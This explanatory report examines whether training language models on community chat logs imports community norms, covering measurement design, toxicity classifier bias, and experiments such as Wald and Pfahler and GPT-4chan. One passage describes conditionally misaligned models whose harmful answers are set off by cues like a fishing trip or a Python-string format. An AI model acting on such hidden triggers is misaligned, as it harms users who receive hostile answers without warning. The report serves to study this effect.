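# Does training on a community's chat logs import that community's norms into a model's behaviour?

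## What are a community's norms, and how could a model learn them?

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Some of that text is conversation, including Reddit threads, posts from the anonymous message boards of 4chan and the social network X, and logs of people talking to chatbots. Reddit alone is divided into thousands of topic forums, called subreddits. Norms differ between these communities. Insults are routine on some political forums, while the rules of r/askscience, a subreddit where the public put questions to scientists, forbid jokes. A model trained on both might only learn how people talk in each place, or it might start to talk like one of the communities everywhere, and perhaps make similar judgments too.

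In this report, "import" means that a model's behaviour moves closer to a community's norms because the model was trained on that community's text. Almost any further training shifts a model somewhat, so to show that the community's text caused the change, experimenters need to compare it with matched text from elsewhere (a control corpus). The definition also depends on what "norms" means, which is less simple than it looks.

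### What counts as a norm

A community's norms are the ways of speaking and judging that its members usually follow and expect of one another. A common behaviour need not be a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing teeth in the morning, which most people do, but not because they expect others to. The entry also shows that a norm can exist when the behaviour is rare, citing the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would have seen very little sharing, even though the norm of sharing explained why they hunted alone.

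Social psychologists call what people typically do a descriptive norm, and what they encourage or punish an injunctive norm. On a forum, the posts show the descriptive norms, while votes, scoldings and moderators' deletions show the injunctive ones.

Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, measured the two separately in 13 subreddits. One set of classifiers scored how formal, sarcastic or supportive a comment was. Another set predicted the comment's net score (upvotes minus downvotes) in that subreddit. A language model then rewrote each comment to change its tone but not its content, for example by making it more casual, and the researchers measured how the predicted score changed. On political subreddits, the predicted score hardly differed between formal and neutral comments, but it fell steeply as comments became more casual than neutral.

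Upvotes are a rough guide to approval, and users often give them for traits other than courtesy. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, had GPT-4o name the traits that made 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits succeed. Only humour and being relatable appeared in at least three quarters of the subreddits in both years studied, 2016 and 2022. Existing automatic measures of supportive, polite or agreeable behaviour missed 82% of the traits on average.

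Tone, toxicity and values can vary independently, so they need separate names. Tone is the manner of speech, including its formality, humour and sarcasm. The subreddit r/shittyaskscience parodies r/askscience and covers the same subjects, but Park and colleagues found that its comments are mostly sarcastic, while those on r/askscience are mostly serious.

Toxicity is rude, hateful or abusive language, which researchers usually score with an automatic classifier. The best-known classifier, Perspective, learned from human raters who judged whether a comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. With it, Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, found that 4.2% of comments on r/NeutralPolitics were toxic in the middle of 2017, against 22.2% across political subreddits. (Later work will need another yardstick: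 Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day.)

Values are what a person, a group or a model treats as good, bad or acceptable. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained classifiers to detect ten basic values in posts from 11,616 subreddits, and to tell whether each post was for or against the value. They found a very negative attitude to conformity on r/Vegan. A toxicity score would miss that attitude because a courteous post can express it. Measuring values is less reliable, however, as two human annotators agreed only moderately on which side of a value a post took (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). Researchers infer a model's values from the stances its answers take on disputed questions (support, neutral or oppose) and from its judgements over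 many prompts.

### Newcomers who adapt without changing

People who join a forum also have to learn its norms. Rajadesingan and colleagues studied how subreddits keep a steady level of toxicity as their members change. Using comments posted between April 2017 and February 2018, they picked 65 political subreddits where the monthly share of toxic comments varied by no more than two percentage points and was more than two points from the average for political subreddits. They then compared newcomers' comments in these subreddits with the same people's comments in other political subreddits in the month before and the month after they joined.

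This let them divide the match between newcomers and forum into four parts. A forum may attract people who already behave that way (selection). Newcomers may adjust before they first post (pre-entry learning) or during their first month of posting (post-entry learning). Or those who fit badly may leave (retention). For r/NeutralPolitics and the much ruder r/uncensorednews, the estimates in percentage points of toxicity were these:

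| | r/NeutralPolitics | r/uncensorednews |
|---|---|---|
| Forum compared with the political average | −18.0 | +14.3 |
| Selection | −2.9 | +4.2 |
| Pre-entry learning | −13.2 | +10.4 |
| Retention | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Post-entry learning | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| Newcomers' change in other political forums | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The figures in the last three rows are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Newcomers had made most of the adjustment by their first comment. Across all 65 forums, each extra point of a forum's distance from the political average was associated with a shift of 0.59 points in newcomers' first comments and a selection effect of 0.28 points. Joining a civil forum did not make newcomers more civil on other political subreddits, nor did joining a toxic one make them more toxic there.

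The researchers could not recover 57% of the 1.4 million comments that moderators had removed. Most of the missing comments disappeared within seconds, so automatic filters probably caught them. Some apparent first comments may therefore be second attempts, but that cannot explain why newcomers to r/uncensorednews became ruder on arrival. The "pre-entry" period may also include months when newcomers were already reading the community without commenting.

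A community's norms about toxicity are probably easy to pick up at a glance, but other norms may take practice. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) found that Reddit users who received upvotes then posted fewer norm-violating comments than they otherwise would have, so they were still learning norms after they joined. The effect was stronger for newer accounts.

Later work mostly supports the idea that people adjust to each community's norms. In *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022), regular users of the most toxic political communities, including the alt-right one, behaved differently when they posted elsewhere, and regulars of the low-toxicity socialist and left-wing communities became more toxic outside them. Park and colleagues found that people who used both r/wallstreetbets, a profane forum for risky share trading, and r/stocks wrote more formally and politely on r/stocks. But *Understanding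 Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) found that 5.8% of abusive accounts broke the toxicity norms of every subreddit they belonged to.

### In-community behaviour and default behaviour

Someone who hurls insults on r/uncensorednews but stays civil elsewhere has learned how people talk on that forum without adopting its manners generally. The question about models depends on the same distinction, here between in-community behaviour and default behaviour. In-community behaviour is what a model writes when the prompt shows that it is speaking in that community, such as a thread headed with the subreddit's name. Default behaviour is what it writes when nothing in the prompt points to the community, as when a user asks for help with a cover letter.

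A model that writes a convincing r/uncensorednews comment on request, and then helps politely with the cover letter, is behaving like the average Reddit newcomer. A change in the model's default behaviour is more serious, because the person with the cover letter never mentioned the forum and has no reason to expect its manners. Whether models keep a forum's norms out of other conversations as well as people do is an empirical question. People have moderators to worry about and some sense of who is listening, whereas a model has only the text in its prompt and the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every conversation.

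### What next-word training rewards

Logs first reach a model in pretraining, the long initial stage in which it does nothing but predict text. The result is a base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words) the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, in view of all the tokens before it. A confident correct guess adds almost nothing to the sum, and a token that the model thought very unlikely adds a lot.

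Suppose that 20% of the replies in a forum's log are hostile, and simplify by treating each reply as a single choice between hostile and civil. If the model gives hostility probability p, its average loss per reply is

−[0.20 ln p + 0.80 ln(1 − p)]

At p = 0.20 the loss is 0.32 + 0.18, or about 0.50 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A far politer model, with p = 0.02, does slightly better on the civil replies but much worse on the hostile ones, for a loss of 0.78 + 0.02, or about 0.80 nats. A model that exaggerates the hostility, with p = 0.60, has a loss of about 0.84. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is at exactly p = 0.20, and for any other share of hostile replies the minimum is where p equals that share. Next-word training therefore pushes a model toward the frequencies in the log, whether or not the members approve of them, so the norm it teaches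 most directly is the descriptive one. The model can learn what members approve of only where somebody wrote it down, in a rebuke for example, or where approval affected which posts survived.

The relevant frequency is conditional, because p depends on the preceding text. A training set might draw a tenth of its replies from this forum, where 20% are hostile, and the rest from places where 2% are. If every thread includes its forum's name, the model with the lowest loss gives hostility a probability of 0.20 inside the forum and 0.02 outside it. If the names and every other clue are removed, the best single probability is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038, nearly double the rate outside the forum. Real text falls between these extremes, since topic and slang can identify a forum even without its name. The loss therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the model confines hostility to the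 forum's context. A good deal depends on what else is in the training set and how clearly the text reveals its source.

### The routes from log to model

Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of how conversation enters a model's training data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens came from Common Crawl, a general archive of web pages. Conversation also influenced this stage indirectly, because the developers graded web pages with a quality classifier trained partly on conversational text. Its examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a subreddit devoted to simple explanations. Pages that scored well could appear in the training set several times. In a second, shorter stage, 5.9% of the tokens derived from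 Reddit, in the form of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini had written from threads on academic subreddits. This conversion can preserve the facts in a thread but probably loses its tone.

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on next-word prediction, using new raw text such as a dump of one subreddit. The loss is the same as before, but the new text may lack the original mix of sources. If every document comes from the forum, nothing in the new data rewards the model for writing differently elsewhere, so its default way of writing can drift toward the forum's.

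Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers to example prompts, and the loss is usually computed on only part of the text. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) excluded every token of the system prompt and the user's message, so its models learned to predict only the assistant's reasoning and answer. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a small model for the Ugandan language Luganda, used both methods in a single training run, with 3,000 steps of loss on all tokens followed by 1,000 steps of loss on only the assistant's words. When an experimenter cuts forum threads into prompts and answers, the choice of which comment becomes the answer therefore matters a great deal, because the model learns to produce that comment and the one before it serves only as the cue.

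Training after the base model uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's pretraining data at 23.7 terabytes and all its later training data at 180 gigabytes, less than 1% as much. But volume is a poor measure of influence, because the later data teaches the model how to answer people.

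Preference optimisation trains a model to favour the answer that raters or voters preferred over another. A forum's votes can supply these pairs, so its approval can directly influence the model. Park and colleagues' vote predictor picked the higher-scoring of two comments 73.9% of the time, and a similar model could stand in for the voters. The frequencies in the log no longer set the target, so if voters reliably prefer the more hostile of two replies, training can push hostility well past 20%. But preference data need not involve a community. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers took the preferred answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one.

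In retrieval, software finds relevant text, such as recent posts on the user's subject, and adds it to the prompt at answer time, without changing the model's weights. xAI blamed this process when its chatbot Grok echoed extremist posts on X in July 2025. Retrieved posts can affect the model's answers only while they are in the prompt.

### A log is a skewed record of its community

Even a model that matched a log perfectly would not match the community behind it, because the loss is computed over comments rather than people. Suppose that 5% of a forum's members write half of its comments, and that 36% of their comments are hostile, compared with 4% of everyone else's. The log is then 20% hostile, as in the example above, but the average member's rate is below 6%. Rajadesingan and colleagues built their statistical model around the average user so that a few very prolific people would not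 dominate the estimates, but ordinary next-word training makes no such correction.

Hostile posters may also change who keeps posting. Kellogg Insight's *Trolls Poison Political Discussions for Everyone Else*, on research by Mamakos and Finkel, reports that such posters drive out more agreeable people who dislike conflict, which makes political divisions look worse than they are.

Moderation has the opposite effect. The public Reddit archive that Rajadesingan and colleagues used omits comments that moderators removed, which makes members look better behaved than they were. This arguably brings the log closer to the community's norms, since a removal is the clearest sign of what a forum will not accept, but it also deprives the model of examples of unacceptable comments. Researchers then filter the data further. Borenstein and colleagues, for instance, dropped posts with fewer than ten upvotes,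 which favours whatever voters liked.

Silent readers leave no text. On a large forum they may well outnumber the people who post, and their expectations about how members should behave can be the same as the posters' or quite different. Their votes may reflect some of these expectations, but a plain transcript does not include votes.

Logs of people talking to a chatbot are a special case, because the users share no forum and the chatbot writes half of each conversation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, in which WildChat supplies 302,406 of about 2.1 million examples. The users wrote the prompts and ChatGPT wrote the replies, so when the loss is computed only on the replies, the model learns the norms of ChatGPT and, indirectly, of the company that trained it. Olmo 3's developers replaced the replies from older GPT models with new ones from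 GPT-4.1, which changed whose norms their model would learn but left the users' prompts unchanged.

The users still decide what the conversations are about, and a few favourite topics can recur often. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning is a later training stage in which the model practises on prompts and receives scores for its answers. In a draft set of 57,819 general chat samples for this stage, four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club* appeared more than 4,500 times in total. The developers then limited every character to at most ten appearances. Pretraining on raw WildChat transcripts would be different, because the users' own lines would count toward the loss as much as the chatbot's.

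## How can one tell that a model has taken on a community's norms?

Training on a rude forum can make a model ruder for reasons that have little to do with the forum. Developers train chat models to avoid toxic language, and later training of almost any kind can partly undo this. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, trained six small chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They then gave the models 2,400 prompts, 1,000 of which they had picked for being severely toxic. The share of toxic replies rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of the six models. For Google's Gemma-2B-IT, it rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, above the 5.0% for the base model it came from.

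Scores on political tests can also shift after fine-tuning on neutral text. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral. They gave every version a 62-question test that places people on an economic and a social axis. Neutral text moved the scores significantly about as often as political text did. Llama 3's social score, for example, shifted on all four tasks with neutral text and on three of the four with political text. The content may still have mattered, because these counts don't measure the size or direction of the shifts. But a test of whether a model has imported norms needs a control corpus, since fine-tuning on neutral text can shift scores too.

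### Four measurements, with and without cues

A sound test uses one instrument to measure the untouched model, the model after training on the community, a copy of the model after training on a control corpus, and the community itself. For the community's own level, the experimenters score posts that they kept out of the training data. Each model also needs prompts with and without cues to the community. The figures in this example are invented:

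| Share of toxic replies | No cue | Forum named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 4% | 12% |
| Model trained on the control corpus | 9% | 15% |
| Model trained on the community | 17% | 28% |
| The community itself | 30% | 30% |

Without a cue, the untouched model starts 26 points below the community. Training on the community raises its rate by 13 points, so the raw shift covers half of the gap:

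(17 − 4) / (30 − 4) = 50%

The control model rose by 5 points without seeing the community's text. Net of the control, the shift is smaller:

(17 − 9) / (30 − 4) = 31%

The 31% estimates how far the model has imported the forum's norms into its default behaviour. When the prompt names the forum, the same calculation gives (28 − 15) / (30 − 12), or 72%, so the model has learned quite well how people talk there and carries some of that over to prompts that don't name the forum. If its rate without the forum named had been 9%, the same as the control's, it would have learned the forum's norms without adopting them as a default.

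With 1,000 replies from each model, the eight-point difference between 17% and 9% has a margin of error of about three points, so the net shift could be anywhere from 20% to 42% of the gap. That range does not include differences between training runs, so experimenters should repeat the training with several random seeds. The community's 30% is also an imperfect target for default behaviour, because it comes from members' replies to one another rather than from tasks such as writing cover letters. For in-community behaviour, experimenters can get a closer match by giving the models the openings of real threads and comparing their replies with the ones that members wrote.

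If the control corpus is an encyclopedia, the comparison mixes the effect of this community with the effect of conversation in general. Another forum of similar size and format is a better control, though it has norms of its own. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, trained copies of one model on six online communities and used no neutral corpus. Using the communities as controls for one another shows that the resulting models differ, but not how far training on ordinary conversation would have moved each one.

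Cues other than the forum's name can trigger behaviour learned in training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none when the user was on a road trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of that model's answers to plain questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 25% when the system prompt specified answers in the form of Python strings.

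The training examples in these experiments were extreme, but the design applies directly to forums. Some prompts fall between one that names r/wallstreetbets and a request for a cover letter, such as those that only mention share prices, use the forum's slang or look like a thread. A test without these prompts could fail to detect imported norms in a model that becomes abusive whenever someone asks about their pension.

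### Toxicity scores

The four measurements are only as reliable as the toxicity classifiers they use, and these make errors that depend on the writer's dialect and on which groups the text mentions. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence on dialect. Its main example is a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the error came from the people who had labelled the data, who called fewer such tweets offensive when the researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, still scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as Standard American English.

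A classifier that is biased against a dialect can make a model seem to have imported a community's norms when it has only picked up the dialect. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 5% of civil comments in Standard American English and 9% of those in African American English. If a model starts to write half of its replies in African American English, the share flagged would rise from 5% to 7%, even though the replies are just as civil. Subtracting the control's rate would not remove this error unless the control corpus contained the same dialect.

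Identity words cause a related error. Wald and Pfahler asked their models about 15 social groups, and the replies about homosexual people had the highest average toxicity in every model. But the classifier treats the word "gay" as severely toxic, and replies tend to repeat words from the prompt. Sentiment classifiers, which score text as positive or negative, likewise lower the score for "poor" and raise it for "rich", so some of the apparent prejudice against poor people may come from the words themselves. Giving every model the same prompts removes this error only if the models repeat the words equally often. One could check for it by replacing the group's name with a neutral word before scoring.

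Classifiers also differ in what they count as toxic. Hawkins and colleagues used one that defines toxicity as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin, whereas Perspective covers rudeness in general. A forum whose members mostly call each other idiots could score high on Perspective and low on the other. So experimenters can't compare a community's toxicity level from an older study with that of a model's replies unless they score both with the same classifier.

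### Stances on disputed questions

To measure values, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, represent a model's value on a topic T, such as immigration, as three probabilities that add up to one:

v(T) = [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

They wrote 50 questions on each of 11 topics, starting from prompts by people in 75 countries, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, was neutral or opposed it, and the researchers averaged these estimates over all the answers on the topic. The drift magnitude for a stance s is the change in its probability between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training):

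M(s) = v(T)ₛ at the later checkpoint − v(T)ₛ at the earlier one

Suppose, with invented figures again, that a model goes from [0.30, 0.55, 0.15] to [0.45, 0.25, 0.30]. The drift magnitudes are +0.15, −0.30 and +0.15. A single score for the model's leaning, support minus oppose, would stay at 0.15, even though the model now takes a side far more often. One would estimate import by subtracting the control model's drift and comparing the result with the community's own vector. The team also measured drift time, the fraction of training that passes before a stance's probability gets close to its highest or lowest point.

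Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels on 100 answers and agreed with 92% of them. That is reassuring, though people may be more likely to accept a label they are shown than to choose the same one themselves.

The wording of the questions is a bigger worry. Many tests slot a topic into a template such as "What is your opinion on X?". In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared such prompts with real ones from chat logs and realistic ones written by Claude Opus 4.8. Human judges ranked Claude's prompts about as likely as the real ones to come from a user, and the templated prompts as clearly less likely. The templated prompts and Claude's prompts gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance. The difference was clearest when the user was supposed to be neutral, where the templates made the model's leaning look stronger than it was.

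Using the same prompts for all models would cancel an error of this kind if it were constant, but training may change how strongly a template affects a model. Prompts from chat logs have a different drawback. Chalkidis drew seed prompts from WildChat, and such prompts could act as a cue for a model trained on WildChat.

### Do questionnaires predict behaviour?

Researchers also give models questionnaires about values and personality that psychologists wrote for people. These are easy to administer, and a model's answers tend to be consistent, but that consistency is weak evidence about behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they gave to various replies to real users' questions. Ratings by 681 people had already linked those replies to particular values.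 Two versions of a values questionnaire ranked a model's ten values in much the same order (an average rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation between either questionnaire and the reply probabilities was only about 0.3.

The same researchers told the models to answer as people of various demographic groups. The models' questionnaire answers shifted in ways that resembled real differences between those groups, but their reply probabilities did not. A model trained on a forum could similarly start giving the forum's answers on a questionnaire but still reply to users much as before.

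The gap between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour also appears when the questions are written for chatbots. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. Across the 25 models, the average correlation between self-description and ratings by human readers was 0.09. Self-descriptions may be mostly generic, since *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24).

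Questions about a specific task predict a model's behaviour better than questions about broad personality traits, under some conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward a task and then had them do it in the same conversation. Across three tasks, on risk-taking, honesty and giving in to social pressure, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40, about as well as they do in people. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. On a fourth task, about implicit bias, models that stated stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped responses. When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, stated intentions and attitudes no longer predicted whether a model would give in to social pressure. Ordinary use is closer to this second setup, because users'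 conversations don't include the questionnaire.

These studies don't fully settle whether questionnaires can detect import. Most of them test whether answers predict differences between models or prompts, but import is a change in one model after training. A questionnaire that ranks models badly might still detect that change. However, Kamal and colleagues found that scores also changed after training on neutral text and when they reworded the instructions, so a change in score may not indicate import. Questionnaires are more useful as a supplement. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used questionnaires with human-written questions and fixed scoring rules to check fine-tuned models without relying on another language model's judgement.

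### What the community approves of

Park and colleagues used VALUESCOPE to estimate approval from votes in 13 subreddits. VALUESCOPE adapts the Return Potential Model, which the social scientist Jackson proposed in 1966. The model is a curve, with the amount of some behaviour, such as sarcasm, on the horizontal axis and the group's approval of that amount on the vertical axis. The highest point, called the point of maximum return, marks the amount that the group likes best. Total approval minus total disapproval shows whether the group relies more on reward or on punishment.

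The curve for a subreddit comes from many comparisons between a comment and its rewritten version. In the researchers' illustration, the comment "ty!" has a formality of 0.2 and a predicted score of 2. Rewriting it as "thank you" raises the formality to 0.4 and the predicted score to 5, so the researchers attribute the three extra points to the added formality.

All 13 subreddits preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, though by different amounts, and r/askscience favoured comments that were both supportive and serious. All relied more on reward than on punishment. Subreddits about gender rewarded approved behaviour generously, while political ones did so sparingly. Norms also changed over time. In r/republican and r/democrats, approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply around the 2020 US election and then declined until 2023. An experimenter therefore has to measure the community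 over the same months the training text covers. Norms that members felt strongly about but disagreed on tended to change more, although these two factors together explained only 9% to 28% of the variation in later change.

An approval curve like this could help to show which kind of norm a model has picked up. Suppose a forum's comments average 0.6 on a sarcasm scale, but members most approve of comments at 0.3. A model that moves from 0.1 to 0.55 has followed how members write, while one that stops near 0.3 has followed what they like. The curve shows only approval, so the experimenter would have to measure the average separately.

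The method also depends on a chain of models, each with its own errors. People familiar with the topics judged 71% of the rewritten comments suitable to post, compared with 91% of the originals, and said they could often recognise the machine's versions by their "politically correct" tone. The vote predictor was trained on comments by people, so its scores for a chatbot's replies are even less certain.

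### Can a language model judge what a community values?

A simpler method would be to show a capable language model a reply and ask whether the community would like it. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this with real comments. Their benchmark has 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits on gaming, science, questions and answers, advice and politics, all posted between May 2016 and February 2017. In each subreddit, half the sample came from the top 5% of comments by net score and half from below the 70th percentile. The models had to tell the high-scoring comments from the others.

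The researchers prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini in four ways. They asked for a direct answer, asked for reasoning first, supplied three labelled examples, or supplied a standard list of human values. They compared the prompted models with two small language models fine-tuned on the subreddits' votes, with classifiers based on BERT (an older language model that processes text but does not generate it), and with simpler statistical methods. The results below are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a method ranks a valued comment above a less valued one, so guessing scores 0.5.

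| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Treating the least toxic comments as the most valued | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, comment only | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, comment only | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, with the subreddit's description and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, comment only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, with the same context as GPT-4o | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, one per subreddit | 0.69 |
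| ModernBERT, trained on all subreddits together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, one per subreddit | 0.74 |

The first row shows that a low toxicity score does not predict approval. Asking for reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score slightly and raised GPT-5-mini's only to 0.55. With plain prompts, the language models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often rejected short or obvious comments, in-jokes and casual swearing that members had liked. It also accepted some authoritative-sounding comments that did not meet the standards of expert forums such as r/AskHistorians.

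Communities differ in what they reward. Polite and supportive language was the strongest sign of a valued comment on the advice subreddits, but counted slightly against comments on gaming, science and politics. Even so, training a separate ModernBERT for each subreddit improved the score by only 0.01. A good deal of what predicts votes seems to be common to many subreddits, though local norms may matter more than this small gain suggests, because each separate model had only a fifteenth of the data.

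Two features of the test exaggerate the weakness of the prompted models. They were asked whether a comment was in the subreddit's top 5%, but half of the test comments were, so a model that applied the 5% rate literally might answer no most of the time. They also answered only yes or no, which AUROC penalises relative to ModernBERT's graded scores. The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned Gemma because it also gave only a label, and it beat GPT-4o by 0.09 with the same context. The votes are noisy because timing and a comment's position in the thread affect them. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

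The result still matters when a language model is used to judge a test of import. A model that has taken on a forum's norms may well write shorter, ruder and funnier replies, the kind that GPT-4o wrongly rejected. Such a judge could easily rate the model as further from what the forum values when it has in fact moved closer. Agreement between judges would not expose the mistake if they all favour the same kind of answer. Contreras found a possible case. On a trait that covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of language-model judges, but at only 0.18 with the ratings of people who read the same replies.

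It is safer to use language models to judge narrow questions, such as whether an answer supports or opposes immigration, than to judge what a community would approve of. A small classifier trained on the community's own votes is better at judging approval, although with a score of 0.74 it still makes many errors. People who do not know which model wrote which reply, ideally members of the community, should check either kind of judge. They should see replies from every model in the comparison, because a judge that is accurate on the original model's polite replies may be much less accurate on the jokes and insults of the model trained on the forum.

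## Does fine-tuning on a community's posts change a model's tone and toxicity?

Wald and Pfahler ran the clearest side-by-side test in 2023. They fine-tuned six copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small base model from 2021, each on conversations from a different community. Two datasets were about finance, one from r/wallstreetbets between December 2020 and February 2021 and one from several cryptocurrency subreddits in August 2021. Two were about COVID-19. One held everything from r/NoNewNormal, a now-banned subreddit opposed to pandemic restrictions, and the other held posts and comments from across Reddit that mentioned the disease. The last two came from religious forums, the Christian site ChristianChat and the Muslim forum Ummah.

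Each training example paired a post with one reply. The researchers stopped after two passes through the data, because models that trained for longer tended to ignore the prompt and talk only about the forum's usual subjects. They then filled six templates, such as "What do you think about ...?" and "My friends are ...", with words for 15 social groups. That made 266 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 50 times, for 13,300 replies per model. One classifier scored the sentiment of each reply from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and another scored its toxicity from 0 to 1. Averaging the published figures over the 15 groups gives these results:

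| Training text | Examples | Mean sentiment | Mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched GPT-Neo) | – | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| ChristianChat | 2.4 million | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Ummah | 1.9 million | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| COVID-19 posts from all of Reddit | 2.8 million | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Cryptocurrency subreddits | 1.5 million | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| r/NoNewNormal | 2.0 million | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| r/wallstreetbets | 1.9 million | 0.00 | 0.40 |

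Training on r/wallstreetbets made the model far more toxic. The classifier's bias against some identity words can't explain the increase, because the WallStreetBets model's lowest score for any group (0.31, for rich people) was about twice the original model's highest (0.16, for homosexual people). According to Wald and Pfahler, nearly every reply from the WallStreetBets model either contained abuse or was about banning someone from Reddit. The prompts did not mention Reddit, yet the model behaved as if it were on the forum.

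ChristianChat is the closest this experiment has to a control corpus. It supplied more training examples than r/wallstreetbets did, in the same format, but barely changed the model's toxicity. So training on a large amount of forum conversation does not by itself make GPT-Neo more toxic, and the content of the posts matters a great deal.

The finance and COVID-19 collections also help separate a community's manner from its subject. The cryptocurrency subreddits and r/wallstreetbets both discuss speculative investment, yet the model trained on the former had a toxicity of 0.16 and the model trained on the latter 0.40. The r/NoNewNormal model was more toxic than the one trained on general COVID-19 talk, though its sentiment was slightly higher. Sentiment seems to depend more on the subject. Wald and Pfahler point out that people who discuss an illness mention symptoms and deaths, which lowers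 the sentiment score even when they are courteous. Conversely, the cryptocurrency model's sentiment was nearly as high as the untouched model's, but it was more than twice as toxic.

Wald and Pfahler report no scores for the communities' own posts, so we can't tell from their figures what share of each community's toxicity the model took on. They compared attitudes to different groups within each model and avoided comparing overall levels between models because the communities differ so much in tone, but a study of import needs to measure that difference. Every prompt was about a demographic group, a subject that attracts insults on many forums, and the models might have been milder about a subject like cooking. The templates also read like short forum posts, so they may have weakly cued the forum's tone. The experiment is good evidence that tone can carry over from a corpus, but it is a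 poor guide to the size of the effect in a 2026 model, partly because GPT-Neo is tiny and old by current standards.

### GPT-4chan and its successors

A less careful experiment had drawn much more attention the year before. In June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a version of the base model GPT-J that he had fine-tuned on posts from 2016 to 2019 on /pol/, 4chan's politics board, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist views are common. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, reports that Kilcher had bots running the model post on /pol/ itself. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 within 24 hours. Users were confused at first, but concluded they were dealing with a bot, largely because of the number of posts. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, disabled access.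 Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning its deployment.

Kilcher thought the model had perfectly captured the board's offensiveness, trolling and distrust. This was an impression, but the posts suggest he was right about how the model behaved within the community. The bots posted only in /pol/ threads, where abuse is normal, so their posts don't show how the model would have answered someone unfamiliar with 4chan. The Decoder reports that models pretrained on larger shares of 4chan text also became more toxic, so Kilcher's model is not the only evidence that such text affects toxicity.

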